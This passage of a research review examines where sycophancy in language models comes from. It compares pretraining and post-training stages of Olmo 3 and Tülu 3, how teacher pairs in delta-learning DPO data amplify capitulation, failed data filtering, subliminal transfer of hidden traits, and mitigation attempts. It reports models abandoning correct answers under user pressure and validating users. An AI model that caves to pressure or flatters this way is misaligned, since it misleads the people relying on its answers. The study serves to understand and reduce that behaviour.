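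Capitulation gave different results from deference. When the user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's questions into fifths by firmness, and the base models gave up at most 20 percent of correct answers in nearly every fifth. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most and DPO reduced the rate, but in Olmo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

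Yao and colleagues infer that deference comes from pretraining and capitulation from post-training. The evidence on capitulation covers only three base models, because the Olmo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter after the user objected. The result also depends on how the objection is worded. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" instead, the Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half the questions, however firm its answer had been. The post-trained models switched on 61 to 100 percent, and most of them were only slightly less likely to change firm answers. The exception was Qwen2.5 Instruct, which changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

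### When yielding first appears

Testing a single base model cannot show when in pretraining a behavior arose. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Haonan Huang and Chengkun Cai tested 741 checkpoints, including 504 from pretraining, across 30 lineages. They used 240 short first-person accounts of actions that a reader might judge wrong or acceptable. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". This gave every checkpoint the same verdicts to keep or change, though a change was not necessarily a mistake.

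The user then stated the opposite opinion, objected without naming a verdict, or made a neutral remark. Capitulation is the rate at which the model abandons the planted verdict under pressure, minus the rate after the neutral remark. The subtraction has a large effect on the scores of early checkpoints. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned 46 percent of planted verdicts after the neutral remark.

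Capitulation to an opposing opinion appeared at different points in training across lineages. In Olmo 3 7B, it jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first public checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. The timing in Olmo 3 suggests that the instruction data caused the jump, but other parts of the training mix changed at the same time, and Huang and Cai do not claim to have isolated the cause.

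In most lineages, capitulation and deference were present before post-training. Capitulation to an opposing opinion changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one, up in some lineages and down in others. The base model's score is therefore a fairly useful forecast of the released model's score for a model like the Olmo 3 7B base, which scores 0.54, but much less useful for one that starts at 0.10.

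Separating the two kinds of objection removes much of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that base models rarely capitulate. Huang and Cai's main figures are for users who state their own opinion, which also swayed the Llama 3.1 base model in Yao and colleagues' test. Objections that named no verdict had a smaller effect on Olmo 3 7B early in mid-training. Capitulation to them was still about zero after 2,000 steps and had reached 0.17 by 4,000.

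Internal signs of sycophancy appear even earlier than the behavior. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found a direction for sycophancy in Olmo 3's activations very early in pretraining, and adding it to the post-trained model still changed its behavior. This shows that the model could represent sycophancy early on, but not how often it would be sycophantic.

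### The disagreement over Olmo 3

Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B gave up 12 percent of its correct answers after SFT and 32 percent after DPO, and they concluded that DPO drives the behavior. On the same test, Tülu 3's rate fell from 11 to 7 percent. In Yang and colleagues' test, capitulation also fell in Tülu 3 but rose only 3.3 points in Olmo 3. The two groups agree on the direction of the change in both models, but disagree on its size in Olmo 3 and on whether DPO or the earlier stages account for most of the behavior.

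Sycophancy scores after each stage, in percent:

| Test | Olmo 3: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Tülu 3: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation, no alternative named (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Capitulation, wrong alternative named (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Capitulation, SycEval (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
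| Agreement with opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy, ELEPHANT (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The wording of the objection is the best-tested explanation. Blank and colleagues' main figures come from objections that do not offer another answer, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." When they tried six wordings that named a specific wrong option, Olmo 3 gave up 97.5 percent of its answers after SFT and 96.7 percent after DPO, so the large increase disappeared. The checkpoints and questions were the same, which leaves the wording as the reason. Every objection in Yang and colleagues' test names an answer, so that test could easily miss a change that appears only when the user names none.

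Wording does not explain everything. The SFT checkpoint was already close to 100 percent in Blank and colleagues' version, but it was at 60.5 percent in Yang and colleagues', which left plenty of room to rise. Half of the objections in the second test also come before the question, in a fresh conversation where the model has not answered yet, so those trials measure deference more than capitulation. If DPO affected only the other half, the overall rise of 3.3 points would imply a rise of about 6.6 points there, still far below the 19 that Blank and colleagues found.

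The two studies also used different questions. Yang and colleagues challenged each checkpoint on the mathematics and medicine questions it had answered correctly. Blank and colleagues drew their common set from the MMLU questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly. Only 1,032 of 14,042 questions qualified, and some of the models have about a billion parameters or fewer. In a side experiment, they used 500 questions that the SFT checkpoint had answered correctly, whether or not the other models had, and it abandoned its answer on 22.6 percent of them. This suggests that the common set lowers the rate of capitulation, although the objections may not have been identical. Nobody has compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints on both kinds of set, so it is only a conjecture that the screening affects the size of the increase.

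Answer format may also matter. Blank and colleagues asked for a single letter and allowed at most ten tokens in the second turn. Yang and colleagues allowed 756, enough to work through a mathematics problem again before deciding. Blank and colleagues also worded several of their objections as orders for the model to correct itself. A model that has become better at following instructions might change its letter for that reason, which would look the same as greater sycophancy. Neither group tested these possibilities.

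Huang and Cai found that capitulation on moral verdicts fell from the Olmo 3 7B base model to Instruct, while capitulation on factual claims, measured by the same method, rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The direction of the change can therefore depend on the subject matter, though these figures compare only the base and final models and do not isolate the effect of DPO.

The base model's score also depends on the prompt format. Its 0.39 came from a plain transcript with the speakers' roles marked. When Huang and Cai put the same factual test into the released model's chat format, the base model scored 0.26 and the final model 0.49. The apparent rise grew from 0.11 to 0.23, mostly because the base model scored lower. The choice of format therefore affects any claim about how sycophantic Olmo 3 was before post-training. It cannot explain the other two groups' dispute over DPO, which concerns the SFT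 and DPO checkpoints.

The studies also differ in whether the first answer was planted or the model's own, and no group has compared the two on the same Olmo 3 questions. From DPO onwards, models on the Instruct route tended to move away from a planted verdict even when the user only asked for a final answer. If they do the same with their own answers, part of the rise that Blank and colleagues measured could be a general tendency to change answers when asked twice. Repeating their test with a neutral second message would settle this.

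The increase that Blank and colleagues found is hard to dismiss, because they used the same questions and objections at both checkpoints and the change is many times larger than the sampling error. DPO clearly made Olmo 3 more willing to drop its answer to an easy question when a user objected without offering another answer. But the SFT checkpoint already gave in almost every time the user named a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that DPO made the model sycophantic in general. A forecast that "DPO will raise sycophancy" can be tested only if it specifies the kind of objection.

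### What RLVR and reasoning training change

In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, Olmo 3's RLVR stage, which trains on answers that a program can check, raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points. This was more than five times the increase from DPO and the largest rise at any stage after SFT in any model they compared. RLVR also added 4.1 points on their capitulation test and lowered social sycophancy by 1.1 points. Blank and colleagues found almost no change at this stage, from 31.6 to 33.0 percent.

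In Tülu 3, RLVR changed each of Yang and colleagues' three scores by 1.5 points or less, possibly because its RLVR stage had no general chat, whereas Olmo 3 Think's included chat responses graded by another language model. If Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with similar grading, the grader may have given higher scores to responses that agreed with the user's opinion. None of the four groups tested this explanation, and a forecaster could not have known from the label "RLVR" alone which of the two results to expect.

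Olmo 3 can also be used to compare a training route that includes reasoning training (Think) with one that doesn't (Instruct). The two share a base model, and Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint. Huang and Cai found that, on moral verdicts at 7 billion parameters, the Think route raised capitulation and the Instruct route lowered it, each by roughly 0.15 or less.

The Think model does not necessarily abandon more verdicts in total, because the measure subtracts the changes that happen without pressure. When the user merely asks again, the Think model tends to keep a planted verdict, while the Instruct model tends to drop it. Suppose one model abandons 20 percent of verdicts after a neutral remark and 80 percent after an opposing opinion, and another abandons 60 and 90 percent. The first scores 0.60 and the second 0.30, even though the second changes its verdict more often in both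 situations. Deference, which compares the effects of opposite opinions from the user, was similar for the two models, at 0.41 for Think and 0.37 for Instruct, compared with 0.42 for the base model.

Capitulation on factual claims rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on the Think route and to 0.50 on the Instruct route. In the 32-billion-parameter versions, it changed by at most 0.06 on the same claims, so even this result may not carry over to a larger model with a similar recipe.

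Huang and Cai read the verdict directly, without letting the Think model reason first, and left its thinking section empty when they sampled full replies. Their results therefore show how reasoning training affected the model's immediate answers. The model might capitulate more or less when it reasons before replying, as it normally would for users.

### Which questions a model yields on

Two models with the same average rate of capitulation can give in on quite different questions. In one of Huang and Cai's accounts, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes 3 would abandon its planted verdict from 12 to 94 percent. For Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct, which comes from the same 8-billion-parameter base model, the chance rose only from 49 to 60 percent. Huang and Cai picked this account for its large contrast, but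 they also compared the models over all 240 accounts.

The researchers tried to predict how strongly pressure would affect a released model on each question. They first used only an earlier or related model's answers without pressure. They then added that model's response to pressure and measured how much of the remaining error this removed on questions held out of the fitting. For Tülu 3 8B, adding the response of its own DPO checkpoint removed 85 percent of the remaining error, compared with 44 percent for its SFT checkpoint and 3 percent for the base model. The best sibling, a model that other developers had trained from the same base, removed 19 percent.

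These percentages apply only to the variation that a model's answers without pressure don't explain. A released model's answers without pressure explained a median of 71 percent of the variation between questions on moral verdicts and 45 percent on factual claims. This fits with the role of firmness, since how far a model's answer can move under pressure depends on where it starts.

The difference between a model's own earlier stage and a sibling matters to an auditor who can examine only some questions closely. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the 48 questions, out of 240, on which pressure had the largest effect. When they made a list of the same length from the model's own DPO checkpoint, about 43 of its questions were also on the final model's list (a precision of 0.90). The sibling's list had 24 questions in common with the final model's (0.50), and a random selection would have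 about 10.

The DPO checkpoint's strong result came on an easy test, because only RLVR separates it from the released model and that stage changed Tülu 3 very little. Forecasting from the SFT checkpoint is harder. Across the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 routes, it removed between 39 and 89 percent of the remaining error on moral verdicts. The base model removed a median of 3 percent and was of little use in most lineages. A developer who has only the base model can estimate roughly how much the released model will give in, but has almost no way to tell on which questions.

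The main exceptions are five experimental versions of Olmo 3 7B that Ettinger and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no SFT or DPO. For these versions, the base model removed between 33 percent of the remaining error (for the one trained to follow instructions) and 94 percent (for the one trained on mathematics). In the chat format, the range was 5 to 76 percent, with the same two versions at the ends. A model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone seems to keep mostly the same weak points.

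Huang and Cai also checked whether a model's internal activations contain information that its answers do not. Adding the activations improved some predictions, by up to 26 percentage points for a sibling of Olmo 3 32B, but a model's own DPO checkpoint remained the best source for predictions.

It is still unclear whether the recipe or chance determines which questions a model yields on. The siblings differ in their data and training methods, but they are also separate training runs. Two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds might also yield on different questions. Huang and Cai's error margins cover variation between questions but not between runs, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. If the seed matters a great deal, an auditor would not know which questions to check, even with the complete recipe.

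## Controlled experiments on preference data and preference methods

Early work looked for the source of sycophancy in what human raters prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic preference dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, then used these features to predict which response the rater preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Responses repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model went on, but less often when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several samples. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces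 sycophancy in large language models*, attached invented user opinions to questions and trained models to give answers that did not depend on them. Ivison and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tried to separate the effect of the preference data from that of the algorithm.

In recent open recipes, unlike the ones Sharma and colleagues studied, other models write the responses and often rank them too. Retraining experiments have also shown that sycophancy can rise even when the individual preference pairs do not favor it, so anyone who inspected those pairs before training would probably have made the wrong forecast.

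### Delta learning

The main retraining experiments concern delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, developed the method after training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a public preference dataset, keeping only responses from weaker models. The model's benchmark average, initially 63.9, fell to 56.1 when it was trained to imitate the chosen responses but rose to 64.5 when it was trained with DPO on the same pairs. They concluded that the model learns from the difference between the two responses, so it can improve even when both are worse than what it already writes.

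Preference training can push a trait far beyond its level in either response of a training pair. Geng and colleagues started with a model that wrote about 6 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the number to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference labels lowered the number to 1.1, and it hardly changed when both responses had three headings.

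Delta learning is attractive because it is cheap. Rating the responses for Tülu 3 with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. These included tests of mathematics and general knowledge, which don't measure whether training also made the model more likely to give in to users.

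### Predicting the student from its teachers

Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the two teachers in Olmo 3's delta-learning data, differ in sycophancy as well as quality. On Blank and colleagues' test, the larger model abandoned 13.6 percent of its correct answers when a user objected without naming an alternative, compared with 0.6 percent for the smaller model. If training amplifies every difference between the teachers, it should also amplify this difference in sycophancy.

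The DPO objective gives a reason to measure the difference as a ratio. Suppose teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one, and let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that they write response y. Given two responses y and z to the same prompt, the odds that y is the chosen one are

[p_C(y) × p_R(z)] / [p_C(z) × p_R(y)].

In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of these odds equals the difference in reward between y and z. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore, up to a constant,

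reward(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)).

With this reward, the formula for the optimum of RLHF and DPO makes the new probability proportional to

starting probability × (p_C(y) / p_R(y))^(1/β).

Responses that the chosen teacher is more likely to write gain probability, and those that the rejected teacher is more likely to write lose it. Now sort all replies to an objection into those that give in and those that do not, and treat each group as one response. The reward for giving in is then ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the teachers' capitulation rates. For the original teachers, this is about 3.1. (Standing firm has a reward of its own, ln((1 − s_C)/(1 − s_R)), which is close to zero when both rates are low.)

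The derivation is about the prompts in the training data, and almost none of these contain a user disputing an answer. It doesn't explain why a difference in how the teachers handle such disputes should reach the student through responses to other prompts, so only an experiment can show whether it does.

Blank and colleagues used nine teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families to write new responses to Olmo 3's delta-learning prompts. They trained 15 new students from the same SFT checkpoint, each on responses from two teachers in the same family. The log-ratio of the teachers' rates predicted the students' rates with an R² of 0.76. The table shows four pairs of teachers, each with the chosen and rejected labels in both orders. Before DPO, the SFT checkpoint's rate was 12.5 percent.

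| Chosen teacher / rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate (%) | Rejected teacher's rate (%) | Student's rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B / Qwen3 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B / Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2 | 44.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B / Qwen3 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B / Qwen3 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
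| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B / OLMo 2 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |

The first two rows show the label swap. Blank and colleagues report 35 percent for the first student in their main text and 38.1 percent in their detailed results. In the original order, the student became nearly three times as likely to give in as the more sycophantic of its two teachers. Imitation alone would not produce this result, but the result is consistent with the experiment with bold headings.

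The swap did not produce a usable way to reduce sycophancy. Training the student to prefer a very weak model's responses reduced its accuracy on MMLU from 56 to 39 percent, partly because the student often failed to state an answer within the token limit. The student still gave in 82 percent of the time when the user named a wrong option. Of the 16 students in the detailed results, which include the original pairing, 13 gave in between 94 and 99 percent of the time to that kind of objection. The teachers' log-ratio is therefore useful only for objections that name no alternative.

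It is also unclear whether the teachers' sycophancy matters or only their relative size, since larger teachers are often more sycophantic. For the 16 pairs, a line based on the log-ratio of capitulation rates has an R² of about 0.77, and one based on the log-ratio of parameter counts has an R² of about 0.82. The two ratios give different predictions when the larger teacher is less sycophantic, as in the last four rows of the table. With the Qwen3 teachers, the student became more sycophantic when the larger teacher wrote the chosen responses, as size would predict, but with the OLMo 2 teachers, it became more sycophantic when the smaller, more sycophantic teacher wrote them.

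Much of the fit comes from one teacher, Qwen3 0.6B, which has by far the lowest capitulation rate and appears in six of the 16 pairs. Without those six, the R² falls to about 0.18 for the sycophancy ratio and 0.50 for the size ratio. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they do not support a precise forecast from the teachers' sycophancy rates. A teacher's size may be a proxy for its general quality, including how well it follows instructions. Following instructions well could itself raise capitulation, because several of the objections are orders.

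Teacher size would be easier for a forecaster to use than teacher sycophancy, because recipes often name the teacher models and their sizes are public. An experiment with a new set of teachers whose size and sycophancy vary independently would show which is the better predictor.

Most preference datasets mix responses from many models. Half of Olmo 3's preference data consists of pairs that GPT-4.1 picked from the outputs of 23 models. Blank and colleagues averaged the capitulation rates of the models behind the chosen responses, weighted by how many each wrote, and did the same for the rejected ones. The student trained on this half alone had a capitulation rate of 21.1 percent, close to the fitted line. Blank and colleagues suggest that drawing on many models makes a large gap between the chosen and rejected averages less likely, and recommend choosing teachers with similar capitulation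 rates.

### The choice of preference method

Blank and colleagues also held the data fixed and changed the training objective. Starting from the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint, they trained on the full preference set with six alternatives to DPO. KTO, for example, learns from single responses marked good or bad, while ORPO and SimPO do not compare the model with a copy of its starting point. The two versions of APO differ in whether they try to make the chosen responses more or less likely in absolute terms. All six still push the model towards the chosen responses and away from the rejected ones. For comparison, they also trained with SFT on the chosen responses alone.

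| Training method | Capitulation (%) | Second answers with no readable letter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 6.1 |
| APO-Zero | 32.4 | 10.7 |
| KTO | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| SimPO | 39.2 | 7.4 |
| IPO | 42.4 | 27.2 |
| ORPO | 44.1 | 0.1 |
| APO-Down | 44.5 | 48.9 |

Every alternative preference method produced at least as much capitulation as DPO. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect depends on contrasting the chosen responses with the rejected ones. The ranking of the methods is less certain. Blank and colleagues used the settings recommended for each method, and ORPO's learning rate was eight times as high as DPO's, so some methods may simply have changed the model more. The figure for APO-Down excludes nearly half of the second answers because they contained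 no readable letter.

The choice of data had a larger effect than the choice of contrastive method. With DPO, the student's rate ranged from 0.2 to 38.1 percent depending on the teachers. Across the seven contrastive methods on the original data, it ranged only from 31.6 to 44.5 percent. These ranges depend on which teachers and methods the team tried, but only changing the teachers turned an increase into a decrease. For a forecaster, the most useful single fact about a preference stage is therefore who wrote the chosen and rejected responses.

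### Why reading and filtering the data did not help

Blank and colleagues found no direct examples of capitulation in Olmo 3's preference data. Only 4 percent of the pairs contain a multi-turn conversation. A keyword search followed by a language model check found 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact. In all 11, both responses complied with the user's request, and the chosen one was better written or more complete.

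They then looked for a more general preference for agreement, a possible cause under the reward theory of Shapira and colleagues. A language model judge scored how strongly each response endorsed a position the user had expressed, without being shown which response was chosen. Agreement was about equally common in chosen responses (5.9 percent) and rejected ones (6.4 percent). When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a claim by the user, it was the chosen response 10.6 percent of the time if the claim was false and 87.3 percent of the time if it was true.

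These labels favor correcting the user, so anyone applying the theory to the pairs would have predicted that sycophancy would fall. The theory may still be right, because the judge assessed agreement with claims in the user's message, while the test measures whether a model abandons its own answer. The reward gaps for these two behaviors may differ in sign.

Blank and colleagues next searched for harmful pairs using the model's internal activations. They measured how DPO had changed the average activations on their test questions. For each training pair, they computed the difference between the activations for the chosen and rejected responses, then removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to that change. Removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

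Logit-linear selection, which picks out pairs likely to produce a given behavior, did not help either. One writes a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that describes the behavior, and measures how much it changes the log-probability of each response. A pair scores highly if the prompt favors its chosen response over its rejected one. The formula is

score = [shift(chosen) − shift(rejected)] / combined length of the two responses.

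Blank and colleagues used a prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure. The prompt alone raised the SFT checkpoint's capitulation rate from 22.6 to 38.6 percent on a separate set of questions. They trained students on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs. Across 12 combinations of training settings, these students were at most 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs, and there was no difference with Olmo 3's own settings.

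Experiments with random subsets of the delta-learning data show why filtering is difficult. The student's capitulation rate rose from 14.3 percent with 10,000 pairs to 17.9 percent with 20,000, 27.3 percent with 50,000, 31.1 percent with 75,000 and 33.0 percent with 100,000. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reach the level of the released DPO checkpoint. A filter that removes 60,000 pairs leaves about 200,000, so it can succeed only if the effect is concentrated in the pairs it removes. Blank and colleagues conclude that the effect is spread thinly across the dataset.

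Both techniques have worked elsewhere. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) studied the DPO stage of OLMo 2 7B, during which the model began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the paper's activation method eliminated 63 percent of this behavior. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced logit-linear selection and used it to pick subsets of ordinary preference data that make a student model behave as if it had been given a particular system prompt. Blank and colleagues reproduced this with sycophancy on Tülu 2.5 preference data, an older collection built without delta learning. Their failure with Olmo 3's data is therefore at least partly due to the data rather than the technique. In the older data, some pairs seem to carry much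 more of the signal than others.

Filtering has had mixed results for other behaviors and training stages. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) compared language model judges, activation methods and gradient methods for filtering Olmo models' SFT data. For most behaviors, though not for refusal, none of the methods did better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", yet removing 10 percent of the documents did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. The methods did work when Rosser and Lee mixed examples known to cause misbehavior into harmless data. Their evidence is preliminary, and a reader who tried to reproduce one of their initial comparisons found a much smaller gap.

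If the signal lies in the dataset as a whole, it may be better to analyze all the data together. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for a system prompt that would make an untrained student reproduce the data as closely as possible. They first learn a string of numbers that acts as a prompt, then ask the model to put it into words and keep the wordings that fit the data best. In one test, a teacher instructed to love a particular animal wrote only number sequences, and the method identified the animal from them in 18 of 20 attempts. It also recovered the instruction behind preference data chosen by logit-linear selection. Both datasets had a written instruction behind them, but Olmo 3's teachers had no instruction to be sycophantic, so the method might instead recover a description of whatever else separates a 32-billion-parameter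 model from a much smaller one.

### Whether the effects carry over to other models

To test whether the teacher effect depends on Olmo 3, Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data lowered the capitulation rate from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. When Qwen3 32B rewrote the chosen responses to the same prompts and Qwen3 0.6B rewrote the rejected ones, DPO raised the rate to 27.0 percent. Training on Olmo 3's preference set raised it to 28.6 percent. The increase therefore appeared with a second base model and a second set of prompts.

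When the user named a wrong option, however, DPO lowered Tülu 3's rate from 71 percent to about 60 percent with each of the three datasets. A developer who tested only this kind of objection would have concluded that the delta-learning data made the model less sycophantic.

Unlike some other cases of hidden transfer, this effect passed between model families, from Qwen3 teachers to Tülu 3. *Subliminal learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2025) found that students did not reliably pick up a preference hidden in number sequences when teacher and student had different base models. Hu and colleagues note that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, as they do in Olmo 3's preference data. A forecaster should not assume that teachers from another model family are safe.

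Blank and colleagues used the same multiple-choice test for all their student models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters and started from one of two SFT checkpoints. Nobody has shown that the same teachers would raise capitulation in a much larger student or change how it responds to opinions or requests for advice.

A study of a method for reducing sycophancy tested more base models, with less consistent results. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, built a reward from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys in which nobody knows the right answers. The model writes 64 responses to a true-or-false question. Each gives an answer and estimates what percentage of people would say "true". An answer earns a reward if it is more common among the 64 responses than they predicted:

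answer score = ln(actual share / predicted share).

If 60 percent of the responses say "false" when the typical prediction was 50 percent, each "false" scores ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and each "true" scores ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A second term rewards accurate predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a very large group and under idealized assumptions, an honest answer scores higher on average than one that follows the user, but they do not prove that training will therefore make a model less sycophantic.

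They applied the procedure to five models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, then measured how often a statement of the user's opinion changed a model's answer. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, with an ordinary prompt and with the prompt used in training.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | −9.2 | −12.3 |
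| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 | −1.0 |

Only SmolLM3 improved significantly with both prompts. Phi-3 improved significantly with only the training prompt, and the team had to choose its checkpoint by hand because the automatic rule picked one that always gave the same answer. Some of the improvement with the training prompt came from models learning to write answers in a readable format. In a separate test of repeated pressure over five turns, all five models held out longer on average, but the gain was statistically clear for only three.

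Some of these differences arise because the models started at different rates. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3 changed only 10 percent of its answers before training, compared with 23 percent for SmolLM3, so it had less room to improve. The test set also has only 100 questions, and each model was trained only once. Even so, a developer who had seen only SmolLM3's fall from 23 to 4 percent would have expected far more improvement from the other four models than they showed.

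Small changes to the reward also mattered. When Mytsyk and colleagues replaced the scoring rule with Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a variant with stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups, SmolLM3's rate rose by 11 points with the ordinary prompt. They suggest that the original works because it rewards rarer answers more, but the variant's score is also noisier, which could explain its failure. Training with Wei and colleagues' synthetic-data method on the same questions, with the correct answers supplied, reduced SmolLM3's rate to 1 percent and used about 1/80 of the compute. When developers have reliable answers, this simpler method seems the better choice.

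### Training for a style of response

Preference data can also favor responses that validate the user and avoid clear guidance. Cheng and colleagues applied their ELEPHANT measures to advice requests from three public preference datasets. Preferred responses validated the user 38 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for rejected ones, and avoided clear guidance 58 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent. Both accepted the user's framing about equally often. The gaps in validation and guidance are small, but they also appeared in the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had studied.

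Cheng and colleagues then used DPO to reduce these behaviors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which worked for validation and indirectness but failed for framing. They built the preference pairs the same way for each behavior, choosing the less affirming response on prompts where people had not affirmed the user and the more affirming response where people had. On general requests for advice, the original model validated users 59 points more often than people did. After training aimed at validation, it did so 12 points less often than people. Training aimed at indirectness reduced the gap in indirectness from 73 points to −4, and also cut the gap in validation to 6 points. Training aimed at framing had almost no effect on framing, with a gap of 32 points compared with 30 before. The scores after training come from a smaller set of held-out prompts.

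Changing a model's style can also affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained models on responses rewritten to be warmer. The rewriting instructions called for caring language, reassurance, an informal tone, and acknowledgment and validation of the user's feelings, while preserving every factual detail and adding little length. Given the instruction to validate feelings, a higher validation score on a test such as ELEPHANT would be unsurprising. The loss of reliability is harder to predict, because the rewriting was meant to keep the facts unchanged. A reviewer who checked only the accuracy of the training responses could easily miss the risk.

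## Experiments on calibration after preference tuning and reasoning training

The best-known results on calibration predate the reasoning training that is now common. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that GPT-4 was also well calibrated after pretraining but lost much of that calibration in post-training. These results concern only the probabilities of the answer options, not stated confidence or willingness to say "I don't know".

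### Token probabilities and stated confidence in newer models

Recent open models are still less well calibrated after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities of the four option letters. Average ECE rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.22 in the post-trained ones, although accuracy improved.

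Most of this increase comes from the training rather than the chat format. Given the same plain text as the base models, the released models still had an average ECE of 0.19. ECE rose in all six pairs, but the size of the increase varied about sevenfold. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.057 to 0.109 and Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.421, so knowing only that a model was post-trained gives a poor estimate of its ECE.

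The models' stated confidence also became less well calibrated, with average ECE rising from 0.39 to 0.61. The team showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked for the percentage chance that it was correct. These ECE values are high partly because three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that said "90 percent" every time would have an ECE of 0.65.

The released models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message. On average, the models' confidence in the assistant's answers was 18 points higher when stated as a percentage and 27 points higher when chosen from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". The researchers tested all four options this way, including those the model would have rejected, so the gap doesn't just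 reflect a model's reasonable trust in an answer it had picked. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced ECE by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases, with no retraining. Two reviewers could therefore get quite different scores from the same model by asking for its confidence in different ways.

### Confident mistakes at each stage of Tülu 3

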